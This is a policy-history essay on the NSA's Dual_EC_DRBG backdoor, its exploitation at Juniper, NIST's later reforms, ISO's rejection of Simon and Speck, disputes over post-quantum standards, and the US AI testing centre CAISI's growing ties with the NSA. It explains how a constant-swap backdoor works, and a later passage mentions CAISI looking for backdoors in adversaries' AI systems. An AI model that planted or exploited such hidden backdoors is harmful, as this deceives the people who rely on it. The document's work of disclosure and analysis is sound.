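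In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) reverse-engineered the software to test whether the new point let someone read VPN traffic. They found that Juniper's second generator never ran, apparently because of a programming error, and that several other changes in the 2008 release also helped an attacker. When the team installed their own *Q*, they could decrypt a VPN connection using only a recording of it. The weakness dated from 2008, so whoever generated Juniper's original *Q* might have been able to decrypt traffic too, though there is no public proof that anyone did.

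Someone who can alter a company's source code can do damage whichever random number generator it uses. Checkoway and colleagues also describe a more ordinary weakness in the unauthorised code, a way to log in to the firewalls remotely without proper authentication. But Dual_EC_DRBG allowed a backdoor that needed only a change of constants. A reviewer would have seen one long, meaningless number replaced by another, with no way to tell which was safer.

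Members of Congress later questioned both Juniper and the NSA. Reuters reported in October 2020 that Juniper had told them a national government, which the company did not name, had converted the NSA's mechanism to its own use. Senator Ron Wyden's office said the NSA had told it in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but that the agency now could not find it.

In 2014, before Juniper's announcement, Felten argued that every suspected NSA backdoor in NIST's standards would also make users more vulnerable to other attackers, including criminals and foreign intelligence services. The NSA had assumed in its documents that a system could be open to the agency and still safe from everyone else. This was plausible as long as nobody else learned *d* or changed *Q*. When Felten wrote, an intruder had already been exploiting the design at Juniper for about two years.

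### Deception, deference and weak scrutiny

If the NSA kept *d*, as it very probably did, its deception was the main cause. In that case, the agency asked NIST to trust its points while hiding that it held *d*, which made them unsafe to trust. NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, wrote that the institute "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard", and Felten believed that its staff had acted in good faith. Preneel called NIST negligent, but without the internal documents he could not tell whether it had been complicit or whether anyone had pressured its staff.

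NIST's own explanation relies heavily on its lack of expertise. It had no specialists in elliptic curves on staff, and its few cryptographers spent most of their time on the generators they knew best. This explains why Kelsey missed the meaning of Johnson's email in 2004, but not the decisions of the next three years. Once Ferguson had described the attack, NIST's staff knew that whoever picked the points could have a backdoor, and they knew that the NSA had picked them. By 2006 they also had evidence that the output was biased, which counted against the algorithm whatever the NSA's motives were. They had enough information to reject Dual_EC_DRBG but deferred to the NSA.

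The committees made it easier to defer. Kelsey recalled that the algorithm had a "champion" among X9's editors and that the group tended to play down outside criticism. Felten thought this was typical of standards committees, which work by compromise and will often accept one determined member's proposal if it seems harmless. NIST was supposed to exercise its own judgement, but it adopted much of the committee's compromise along with the text. NIST's records were also so poor that it later struggled to establish what it had decided and why.

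Companies had less reason than NIST to trust the points and more freedom to avoid them, since SP 800-90 offered three other generators that were much faster. But most companies had no cryptographers to question a federal standard, and the certification they paid for could not have revealed the backdoor. Independent laboratories tested whether a product followed the standard, and a product with the backdoor fully complied.

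## How NIST changed its rules after 2013

On 10 September 2013, five days after the first stories about the NSA's programme to weaken encryption, NIST issued a special bulletin that strongly advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG until it had resolved the security concerns (NIST, 2013). It gave the public 60 days to comment on the whole standard and conceded that the standard had never described where the algorithm's default points came from.

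NIST could have kept Dual_EC_DRBG and generated new points by a method anyone could check, but it later explained that the comments showed the public had no confidence in the generator. In April 2014 NIST removed it from the draft revision of SP 800-90A and planned no transition period. NIST (2014) also advised federal agencies and other buyers to ask their suppliers whether their products relied on it. NIST published the final revision, with the other three generators, in June 2015.

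Removing one algorithm did nothing to prevent a repeat. NIST had started to review its procedures in November 2013, and in February 2014 it published a draft of *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NISTIR 7977). The draft was NIST's first attempt to write down how it made cryptographic standards, four decades after it first asked the public for a cipher.

In December 2013 the panel that President Obama set up after the Snowden leaks urged the US government to "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards". NIST could follow that recommendation but couldn't impose it on the NSA, so NIST's reforms had to work even if the NSA changed nothing.

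### Seven outside experts

NIST also asked the VCAT, its main outside advisory board, to examine its work on cryptography. The VCAT recruited seven experts, whom it called the Committee of Visitors. They held two conference calls and met at NIST for one day. Federal law on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one, and NIST published all seven in July 2014. Several of the experts noted that they had not seen the original emails and had relied on NIST's own account of events.

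They agreed that NIST had trusted the NSA too much, but they had different explanations for how that had happened.

Edward Felten thought NIST had shown poor judgement. Even if it had known for certain that the NSA had no backdoor, he argued, it should have rejected the official points, because the mere appearance of a backdoor would put people off the standard. He suggested that NIST could have made the generator acceptable by picking new points in a public ceremony, or by passing the output through a one-way calculation that hid the internal state. The second method would also have protected users if a company, or an intruder at a company, substituted its own points, as happened at Juniper.

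Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, put more of the blame on NIST's dependence on others. NIST had "just a handful of cryptographers", too few for the number of standards it published. He was also the bluntest about the NSA, which he said had been caught with "its hands in the cookie jar". Rivest could see why the agency might want a standard that only it could break, which might seem to serve both of its missions. But he thought such a standard needed open democratic approval, which it would probably never get.

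Bart Preneel thought NIST published too much. Outside researchers had examined the entries in its competitions closely, but they had no time to keep up with its many Special Publications, some of which got too little scrutiny. Steven Lipner focused on the practices of NIST's staff, who had handled objections informally and kept incomplete records. He warned them against deferring to people from other agencies because of rank, experience or friendship.

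Vint Cerf, a Google vice president and one of the designers of the internet, was the most sympathetic. He thought NIST's staff were "probably overly hard on themselves". But he too concluded that NIST needed enough mathematicians to evaluate algorithms without the NSA.

The other two members were not cryptographers. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief legal officer, saw an unmanaged conflict of interest. In her view, the NSA's dual mission made its advice look improper whether or not it had done anything wrong. Companies have routine ways of handling such conflicts, and NIST could do the same, for example by excluding the NSA from the final decision on anything it had contributed. Fran Schrotter, a senior executive at ANSI, wanted written procedures, audits and a right of appeal. She did not discuss the role of the X9 committee, which ANSI accredits, although Felten counted that role among the causes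 of the affair.

### How far to separate from the NSA

None of the seven wanted NIST to do without the NSA's advice altogether. Felten pointed out that the NSA had strengthened the S-boxes in DES. In the 1990s it had also corrected a flaw in its own hash function, SHA, although Rivest noted that it never published its reasons.

Lipner would have changed the relationship least. He wrote that NIST "should not hesitate to seek NSA's advice", provided it had staff who could judge that advice and was willing to reject it. If the two agencies disagreed, NIST should take the dispute to the White House, where officials could weigh national security against trade and the country's reputation. Richey opposed appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's mission. The record supports her, because NIST had a right of appeal under the 1989 memorandum and still lost the important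 arguments.

Felten found that the agencies had replaced that memorandum in 2010. He thought the old one might have given the NSA a veto, and that the new wording was closer to the law. But the clause he quoted still required a joint working group, half chosen by the NSA, to review new security techniques before NIST made them public, "to ensure they are consistent with the national security of the United States".

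Preneel went further and wrote that, ideally, the law should no longer require NIST to coordinate with the NSA. He still expected NIST to want the NSA's comments, but he wanted a public record of every one.

Rivest made the most demanding proposal. He said NIST should ask the NSA whether any current standards would be unacceptable "if everyone knew what the NSA knows about them". If the NSA refused to answer, he said, NIST should treat every standard with significant NSA input as tainted and replace it early, unless the standard had a mathematical proof of security that outside cryptographers accepted.

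Rivest's proposal would have protected users against a second Dual_EC_DRBG, but it would also have excluded sound designs. The S-boxes in DES made the cipher stronger, but they had no such proof, and the NSA would not have explained them in 1977. Secrecy rules might also prevent the NSA from explaining a design even if it had nothing damaging to disclose. Rivest was in effect willing to reject some sound standards to be sure of removing the bad ones, which is easier to defend when there are good replacements.

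The experts also disagreed about the elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for NIST's signature standard. Rivest wanted NIST to drop them and teach users to choose their own. Felten wanted a new set, generated in public, with the old curves still allowed for compatibility. Preneel reported that most experts believed the curves were sound, but he wanted NIST to publish the complete method for generating them and consider adding new ones. NIST replied that it knew of no successful attack on the curves and began to reconsider them. In 2023 it approved additional curves from outside the government, including one designed by Daniel Bernstein, and kept the NSA's most widely used curves.

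### What NIST did about each recommendation

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT) adopted a short consensus report on 14 July 2014, in a meeting that lasted 40 minutes. The committee also asked NIST to respond to the seven individual reports, according to its *Minutes of the July 14, 2014, Meeting* (2014). NIST replied in February 2015 and issued the final NISTIR 7977 on 31 March 2016. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described the document as part of an effort to rebuild trust.

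The VCAT's first recommendation was openness. NIST promised to publish the comments it received on drafts, respond to them publicly and explain every substantial change. It would consider holding a competition when cryptographers had not yet agreed on the best approach, as it did in 2016 for ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. It also proposed withdrawing six old standards, including the one for the Clipper chip, which was still officially in force after 20 years although hardly anyone had bought the chip.

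Some of these promises were weaker than they looked. NISTIR 7977 guarantees at least 90 days for comments on a new federal standard (FIPS), but only 30 for a Special Publication. That is less than the six and a half weeks NIST had allowed for the Special Publication containing Dual_EC_DRBG, and the paper on the generator's bias still arrived too late. In its 2015 reply, NIST said it was setting up an appeals mechanism, only for complaints that it had not followed its own process, but the final document doesn't contain one. Richey had complained that the first draft didn't indicate that anything had gone wrong, and the final version doesn't mention Dual_EC_DRBG either.

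The second recommendation was to hire more cryptographers. Rivest had suggested at least two for each standard, or about 40 to begin with. Charles Romine, who directed the NIST laboratory responsible for the work, told the VCAT in *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* (2014) that the cryptography group had gained only one new employee, one guest researcher and one academic from Georgetown University. NIST had also formed a research group with four universities in the Washington area.

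In the 2015 budget, NIST directed an extra $6 million to cryptography and related computer security. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology welcomed this in its *2014 Annual Report* (2015) and described the goal as a research programme that did not depend on the NSA. But the money also had to cover outside research, and NIST did not say how many cryptographers the money would pay for. The committee's chairman, Tony Haymet, had already doubted that NIST had the resources for everything people expected of it, calling the task "mission impossible", as reported in FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA*.

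The VCAT also wanted NIST to be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST already had the legal right to do so, and NISTIR 7977 states more clearly than before that NIST makes its own decisions and needs its own experts to make them well. NIST also promised to manage conflicts of interest, but it did not set out a procedure for disputes with the NSA or adopt Richey's idea of excluding contributors from decisions about their own work.

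NIST made a more definite change to how it records contributions to its standards. At the panel's meeting in May 2014, its staff admitted that some of the NSA's comments on draft standards had never entered the public record. Under the new rules, NIST names the NSA as the designer of any algorithm that comes from the agency. It also acknowledges any contribution that significantly affects a standard, even one made at the two agencies' private monthly meetings. If part of the advice is secret, NIST promises to "make every effort to provide a meaningful summary".

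NIST also has to explain the design of any new algorithm and where its constants came from. If these rules had applied in 2006, readers would have known that the NSA had designed Dual_EC_DRBG and supplied its points. That would probably have alarmed cryptographers before companies started using the algorithm. But NIST does not have to show that nobody could have rigged the constants. The NSA had told NIST that it generated the points "in a secure, classified way", and readers who learned this would still have had no way to check them.

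Finally, the VCAT asked NIST's managers to review the relationship with the NSA and request changes wherever it got in the way of good standards. NIST posted the memorandum between the agencies online and said in February 2015 that it would write a new version. The final NISTIR 7977 mentions a memorandum, but not whether the two agencies had revised it.

### What NIST could not change

Only Congress could end NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA. In 2014 Representative Alan Grayson proposed ending it through an amendment to the law that authorises NIST's work. He had already written to NIST's director to ask what the agency had done about the experts' warnings and had requested its internal records. His amendment did not become law, and Congress kept the duty when it updated the wider law on federal information security later that year.

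Repeal would have let NIST decide when to talk to the NSA and might have reassured foreign users, but it would not have given NIST more mathematicians. Rivest called the NSA's collection of cryptographers the largest in the world and said that on technical ability alone it would top anyone's list of advisers. With a few dozen specialists, NIST would still have wanted the NSA's help, and on some subjects it would still have struggled to check the NSA's advice.

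NIST also could not make the NSA disclose what it knew. In its 2015 reply, NIST did not answer Rivest's proposal to ask the NSA about existing standards. Even during the review, NIST could not give the outside experts its own correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had cleared it, and could only ask the agency to hurry. The new rules commit NIST to publishing more of what the NSA tells it, but they can't expose a weakness that the NSA withholds.

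### The rules in use since 2016

Preneel had wanted NIST to review its standards regularly and to have an emergency procedure for withdrawing them. NIST promised regular reviews in NISTIR 7977, and in 2021 it set up a board to carry them out, aiming to review each publication every five years. The board asks for comments, proposes a decision and then asks for comments on the proposal. If NIST finds a dangerous error, it can skip this process and withdraw the document immediately (NIST, 2021).

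One recent review covered the SP 800-56 series, three documents about how computers agree on keys. Joint teams from NIST and the NSA had written the first two, and Rivest had complained in 2014 that NIST's staff should easily have written them alone. The board began its review in December 2024. After a first round of comments, it proposed to update one document, keep another unchanged and revise the third. NIST (2025) invited objections until 15 September 2025. It confirmed all three proposals in January 2026.

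This review process is far more orderly than NIST's handling of Dual_EC_DRBG, but reviews are often late. NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project* lists a key management guide from January 2015, and the board did not ask for comments on it until July 2025. NISTIR 7977 was itself due for review by 2021, but in May 2026 NIST still listed the March 2016 version as the only final one.

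## What happened to foreign trust after 2013

Most foreign governments and companies kept using NIST's encryption standards, even though Dual_EC_DRBG had given them a good reason to stop. But many became much warier of anything the NSA had designed, and the agency met this distrust when it asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt two of its ciphers.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

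The NSA published Simon and Speck in June 2013, the same month that newspapers began to report on Snowden's documents. Both are block ciphers, like DES and AES, but designed for devices with very little computing power, such as sensors and electronic tags. Simon is better suited to hardware and Speck to software. NSA officials told Reuters in 2017 that they wanted the government's commercial suppliers to use the ciphers, and that ISO approval would make this more likely.

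ISO didn't urgently need Simon or Speck. Tech Monitor pointed out that ISO already recognised two ciphers for small devices, PRESENT from the French company Orange and CLEFIA from Sony. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's protective side until 2017, said his unit had not developed Simon and Speck and there were "probably some legitimate questions" about whether anyone needed them. When ISO first asked its members for their views, only four countries replied. The United States and Russia were in favour, and Germany and Norway were against.

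The delegates mainly wanted a design rationale, in which a cipher's designers explain their choices and describe the attacks they have tried. Designers normally publish one, but the NSA had not. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, one of the ciphers' designers replied that writing one was not the designers' job. Delegates present remember another NSA official, Debby Wallner, calling Dual_EC_DRBG the "elephant-in-the-room" and saying that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. Wallner had worked on that standard too. Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, then emailed dozens of cryptographers for support. He asked how companies and citizens could be expected to use algorithms from a source that had compromised ISO's standards "just a few years ago".

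ISO had also appointed two of the ciphers' designers as editors of the draft standard, so they were answering objections to their own work. They made concessions slowly, first dropping the versions with the smallest blocks and later every version with a block under 128 bits. In 2017 they finally produced a 22-page paper on the design.

The paper made the argument worse. Simon, like DES, scrambles each block in a series of rounds, and its security margin is the share of rounds left over after the best known attack. According to the paper, all versions had a margin of more than 25%, and the average was about 30%. ISO's experts tried to check this using the paper's own figures. For 128-bit blocks, the best single patterns an attacker could follow lasted 37 rounds. The paper added that several patterns together might reach 50% further, which makes 55.5 rounds, and an attacker can usually add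 a round at each end. Simon's version with a 128-bit key has 68 rounds, so the margin was

(68 − 57.5) / 68 ≈ 15%

The experts found that no version of Speck had a margin above about 18%. The NSA replied that the 50% had been a very cautious upper limit, and changed it to 25%. With 25%, the same calculation gives Simon a margin of 29%, close to what the paper had claimed. A margin of 15% doesn't mean anyone can break the cipher. But the delegates couldn't tell whether 50% or 25% was right, because the NSA had not shown how it arrived at either figure.

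In Berlin in October 2017, delegates asked the NSA's editors whether the agency had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. Ron Rivest had suggested in 2014 that NIST ask the NSA much the same thing about existing standards.

ISO tries to reach consensus, and a draft normally needs the support of two thirds of the countries that vote for or against it. Simon and Speck went through three such ballots:

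| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

In the first ballot another 26 countries abstained, more than voted either way. Many national bodies don't have the experts to judge a cipher, so a few determined delegations had a lot of influence. In April 2018 the working group met in Wuhan and voted on whether to cancel the project. Eight countries voted to cancel, four voted for another ballot and four abstained.

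Ashur and Luykx (2018) celebrated the result as a narrow escape in their talk *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*. The title is too strong, because nobody had found a backdoor in either cipher. The working group said that the cancellation was not a verdict on the ciphers' security. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but he told Reuters that trust in US government participants "is now non-existent".

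The delegates may have turned down two good ciphers. The NSA had also refused to explain the S-boxes in DES, which turned out to be stronger than outsiders feared. But NBS had no other serious candidate in the 1970s. ISO already had two, so it lost little by insisting on an explanation, and after Dual_EC_DRBG the NSA could no longer expect people to accept its designs without one.

The NSA got part of what it wanted. According to its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio-frequency tags. A different committee was responsible for these, and ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024.

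### Ciphers from outside the US government

After 2013, internet engineers also used more cryptography that no government had designed. Daniel Bernstein had proposed the elliptic curve Curve25519 in 2005 and published the cipher ChaCha20 in 2008. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, supports ChaCha20 alongside AES.

Some of the distrust was a reaction to Snowden's documents. After the Dual_EC_DRBG story broke, several cryptographers publicly questioned the elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for NIST. Kostyuk and Landau think these doubts had no real basis, since nobody has found a weakness in the curves and the NSA's protective side had produced them. Standards groups still began to consider replacements.

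But engineers also had practical reasons to like Curve25519. Bernstein had published working code for it, and it was fast. Google chose it for TLS without consulting NIST or the internet's own standards groups, and Google was big enough that others followed. Microsoft's researchers had prepared a rival proposal with a careful method for generating curves. Kenny Paterson, who co-chaired the group that discussed the proposals, said some members had private misgivings about Microsoft's proposal because of how the company had behaved in the past.

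China and Russia have promoted their own algorithms since long before Snowden. The Soviet Union adopted its GOST cipher as a standard in 1989. China published its SM4 cipher in 2006 and an elliptic curve system, SM2, in 2010. Both governments would probably have wanted their own cryptography even if the NSA had never been involved in civilian standards. Kuznyechik, a Russian cipher that Russia took to ISO, came later, in 2015. In 2019 the researcher Léo Perrin found an unexplained structure in its S-box, which Russia's security service, the FSB, had helped to design. ISO's experts were suspicious of that too, and the cipher's supporters withdrew it.

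### Why NIST kept its position

Kostyuk and Landau argue that NIST recovered from the affair within a couple of years and is still the only organisation that can produce encryption standards most of the world will accept. They base this on NIST's record since 2013 and on interviews with its staff, academic cryptographers, engineers and European officials.

Most of the cryptographers interviewed blamed the NSA more than NIST. Steven Lipner, who had reviewed the affair in 2014, called it something "that happened" to NIST. Bart Preneel, who had accused NIST of negligence in the same review, now thought it was "doing a good job". NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and had since more than tripled that number. Their division's budget rose from about $9 million in 2004 to $32 million in 2021. NIST also hosts five or six guest researchers a year, and foreign governments pay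 for some of them.

An anonymous Asian cryptographer gave Kostyuk and Landau a less flattering reason for working with NIST. The cryptographer said that if NIST picks your algorithm, it is "used all over the world". No other standards body can guarantee the winner a federal market, as NIST can.

NIST's potential rivals all had problems of their own:

- The European Union had excellent cryptographers, two of whom had designed AES. But EU governments treat cryptography as a matter of national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each country. Senior European cryptographers said that Germany, France and Britain had opposed any joint European effort. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent its early years on Crete, which made it hard to attract experts.
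- Japan set up its own committee to recommend ciphers in 2000, but few people outside Japan used the Japanese designs on its list.
- Israel had some of the world's best cryptographers, but other governments feared that an Israeli standard might hide a backdoor.
- Large companies could afford to run a competition, but few people would trust them to judge it fairly.

This better explains why people still use NIST's standards than whether they trust NIST. A cryptographer who thinks the NSA might interfere still has good reason to enter a NIST competition, because the winning design will end up in everyone's phones either way. Many of the people Kostyuk and Landau interviewed also worked with or for NIST. Kostyuk and Landau did talk to sceptics, including Bernstein and Tanja Lange, but describe Bernstein as "largely an outlier".

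Writing in 2022, after President Trump's first term had made allies less confident in American promises, Kostyuk and Landau doubted that the arrangement would last for ever. They still thought Europe was unlikely to break away. China worried them more, because it could sell network equipment with Chinese cryptography to countries in its Belt and Road investment programme without persuading any international committee.

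### The post-quantum competition

NIST's next big project depended much more on foreign help. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly factor numbers and find discrete logarithms, which would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves. Nobody has publicly shown a machine that large, but a spy can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until one exists. New "post-quantum" methods therefore have to be in use years before such a machine is built.

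In August 2015 the NSA advised suppliers who had not yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for post-quantum algorithms instead. The advice was sensible, but by then people were looking for hidden meanings in almost anything the agency said, and Kostyuk and Landau note that outsiders were unsure whether the NSA was really worried about quantum computers or had found a weakness in elliptic curves.

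NIST called for post-quantum designs in 2016. It received 82, from people living in 25 countries on six continents, compared with 15 complete entries for AES. Of these, 69 went into the first round (Ahmed, Zhang and Gangopadhyay, 2025, *A Survey of Post-Quantum Cryptography Support in Cryptographic Libraries*). As with AES, the designers attacked each other's work in public while NIST narrowed the field. In July 2022 NIST selected Kyber for agreeing on keys and three other designs for signatures. Most of Kyber's designers worked in Europe. NIST issued three of the four designs as standards in August 2024, including Kyber, which it renamed ML-KEM.

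ML-KEM relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a simplified form, the public key contains a table of numbers *A* and a list *b*, where

*b* = *As* + *e* mod 3329

and *s* and *e* are secret lists of small numbers. Without *e*, anyone could find *s* with school algebra. The small errors in *e* spoil that method, and the best known attacks take an impractical amount of time. The smallest version, Kyber-512, has 512 unknowns in *s*, and the larger ones have 768 and 1,024.

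Such a system leaves less room for a Dual_EC_DRBG-style backdoor, because users generate their own *A* from a fresh random seed. A secret mathematical attack is still possible, and outsiders who search for one can't be sure of finding it in time. SIKE, a design based on elliptic curves, survived five years of public scrutiny and reached the fourth round. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

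According to Ahmed and colleagues, the NSA told operators of national security systems in 2022 to move to the new algorithms, starting with some uses in 2025 and finishing by 2035. As with AES, this is some evidence that the NSA trusts ML-KEM. It is weaker evidence about the smaller versions, because the NSA approved only the largest for these systems.

### The lawsuit and the Kyber-512 estimate

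Bernstein had a stake in the competition, having worked on SPHINCS+, one of the signature designs NIST chose, and on NTRU Prime, a rival to Kyber that lost. In August 2022 he sued NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for records of its dealings with the NSA over the project. He argued that NIST had promised openness after Dual_EC_DRBG and was now withholding the documents that would let people check. NIST has since released records in instalments.

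In October 2023 he accused NIST of overestimating the security of Kyber-512. NIST's rules required the weakest acceptable design to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. By some estimates, the calculations in an attack on Kyber-512 would take fewer operations than that. NIST answered that the attack would also need an enormous amount of memory, and that fetching data from it would make the attack much harder.

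Bernstein agreed that memory matters but said that NIST had multiplied two amounts of work that it should have added. Suppose each step of an attack takes a million arithmetic operations, and fetching data takes the equivalent of a billion more. The step then takes slightly over a billion operations in total. Multiplying the two figures would give a million billion and make the attack look about a million times harder than it is.

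Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, told New Scientist that NIST disagreed with this analysis, and that intelligent people could differ because the science was uncertain. He said Kyber-512 met the requirement, but he recommended Kyber-768 in practice, as Kyber's designers did.

Even if Bernstein is right about the arithmetic, no known attacker could come close to breaking Kyber-512, and the mistake would not show that the NSA was involved. The dispute is also healthier than the argument over Dual_EC_DRBG's points, because anyone with the training can follow both calculations and nobody needs a secret number to settle it.

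### Using ML-KEM alone

The most bitter dispute has been about how to add ML-KEM to TLS. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, writes that protocol. Its usual approach is a "hybrid", in which two computers agree on one secret using ML-KEM and another using an older method, then combine them into a single key, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. The main hybrid pairs ML-KEM-768, which NIST standardized, with Curve25519, which became popular partly because it had not come from the US government.

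The NSA prefers ML-KEM alone for the systems it protects. In its guidance, the agency says it has confidence in the new algorithms and doesn't require hybrids for security, though it accepts them where products need them to work together. Using one method makes the software simpler, but it makes messages only slightly smaller, since a Curve25519 key takes up 32 bytes and an ML-KEM-768 key takes up 1,184. Germany's and France's security agencies recommend hybrids.

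In 2025 an IETF working group took up a document on using ML-KEM alone. Bernstein appealed repeatedly and set out his objections in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), which has a section on the NSA's influence over post-quantum cryptography. The board that heard the complaint rejected it in June 2026. Williams noted in *NSA up to their old tricks* (2025) that Bernstein alleges only that ML-KEM might turn out to be weak, not that it has a backdoor. SIKE had turned out to be weak, and new results on lattices in late 2026 made the worry more concrete, though they did not break ML-KEM.

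IETF chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" rather than holding formal votes, and here they needed three attempts. In December 2025 they found no consensus. The largest group of participants wanted to publish the document as it stood, but a significant number wanted changes first, and a small, vocal group wanted no document at all. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew Lee (2026) put the second count, from February 2026, at 22 to 21 against publication. Lee was campaigning against the document, and the chairs published no count of their own. Lee also complained that an NSA employee who had never appeared on the mailing list before had written in support from an agency address.

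The third round ended in July 2026. According to Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, the chairs then declared rough consensus and put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and recognised experts. Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum team, asked for the numbers and the method behind them. The chairs replied that they would release no further analysis.

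Ivezic, a consultant who thought publication was reasonable, criticised the chairs for giving a fraction and then refusing to explain it. Supporters of the document had a good argument, since mobile and Wi-Fi standards bodies wanted a stable reference. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, also pointed out that publishing instructions for an option is not the same as recommending it. Lange replied in effect that buyers would take publication as an endorsement anyway. Dual_EC_DRBG is a fair precedent for her worry, since it too was only one option in a standard that included better ones.

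The IETF approved *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), and by October 2026 it was waiting for final editing. The document marks all three versions of ML-KEM "N", meaning the IETF has taken no position on whether they are suitable. The IETF does recommend the hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519.

After the researcher Jacob Appelbaum raised a problem with the key exchange, Connolly also added a warning to the text, citing the 2014 attacks on Dual_EC_DRBG. To agree on a key, the server takes 32 bytes from its random number generator and sends them to the client in encrypted form. The client decrypts them, so an attacker who connects as an ordinary client sees raw output from the generator. With Dual_EC_DRBG, 32 bytes would be more than a full block. Kyber's designers had guarded against this by hashing the random bytes first. NIST removed that step from ML-KEM because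 the standard already requires an approved generator, but Dual_EC_DRBG had been approved for eight years.

### China's separate programme

China is running its own process for selecting post-quantum algorithms, separate from NIST's. Kostyuk and Landau noted in 2022 that it had held a competition, and in February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited designs from around the world. If China chooses different algorithms from NIST's, companies that sell in both markets may have to support two sets.

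China had been replacing foreign cryptography with its own since at least 2006, so the Dual_EC_DRBG affair did not cause that policy, but it gave Chinese officials a better argument for it. The affair probably also made the argument more persuasive in countries that buy Chinese equipment, though there are no good figures on that.

### What can be measured

The NSA's loss of trust is the easiest to document. Before 2013 it could get an algorithm through ISO with very little explanation, as it did with Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2018 it failed to get Simon and Speck through, even though it had provided a design paper and made several concessions, and neither cipher had a known break.

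By the available measures, NIST lost much less trust. More people entered its post-quantum competition than had entered the one for AES, and the IETF built the resulting algorithms into TLS. But these figures measure participation and use rather than trust. A bank in Frankfurt would count as a satisfied user of ML-KEM even if it adopted the algorithm only because its software supplier had. Nobody appears to have surveyed foreign users before and after 2013 to find out how many changed their minds about NIST.

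The recommended hybrid combines NIST's standard with another algorithm, so foreign users can keep the standard and still protect themselves if it fails. Because this is a reasonable precaution with any new mathematics, a company's use of the hybrid isn't a simple measure of distrust in NIST or the NSA.

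## AI model testing moves toward the NSA, 2023–2026

The government's AI testing centre began working with the security agencies within a year of its founding. The Commerce Department created it inside NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. Its job was to test the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models, and write guidance for other testers. In August 2024, the institute announced its first voluntary agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not provide for any public account of the tests.

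A civilian institute could not do all the testing. To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, for example, testers have to compare its answers with secret information. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the work. The institute would be the developers' main contact in government and would lead unclassified tests for several risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks. The NSA, in coordination with the institute, would develop quick classified tests of how much a model could help with hacking.

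The next month the institute set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to coordinate the testing. The institute, a civilian body, chaired it. At this stage the NSA was one of several agencies with members on the taskforce, along with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) described the new name as a sign of the administration's "embrace of AI development". Lutnick said in a Commerce Department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though most of the testing he kept was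 about national security.

NIST says CAISI's current mission includes looking for backdoors in the AI systems of "adversaries" and developing test methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. CAISI must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. NIST's encryption standards spread abroad partly because people thought NIST was neutral between countries. Because CAISI is officially required to favour the United States, foreign readers have reason to be careful with its results even when the NSA is not involved.

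The centre's name changed again after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of AI (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### Money and staff

Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million came from a government technology fund, as half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI's closest counterpart, had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

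CAISI has some very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC17 News that the centre had fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big AI companies, and that it needed both for rigorous testing.

The reports that developers publish alongside new models also suggest that CAISI is the weaker of the two institutes. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. This isn't conclusive, since CAISI may have reported flaws that nobody made public. Still, NIST deferred to the NSA over Dual_EC_DRBG partly because it was short of experts. Bills in Congress would give CAISI more money.

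### Mythos and the May 2026 agreements

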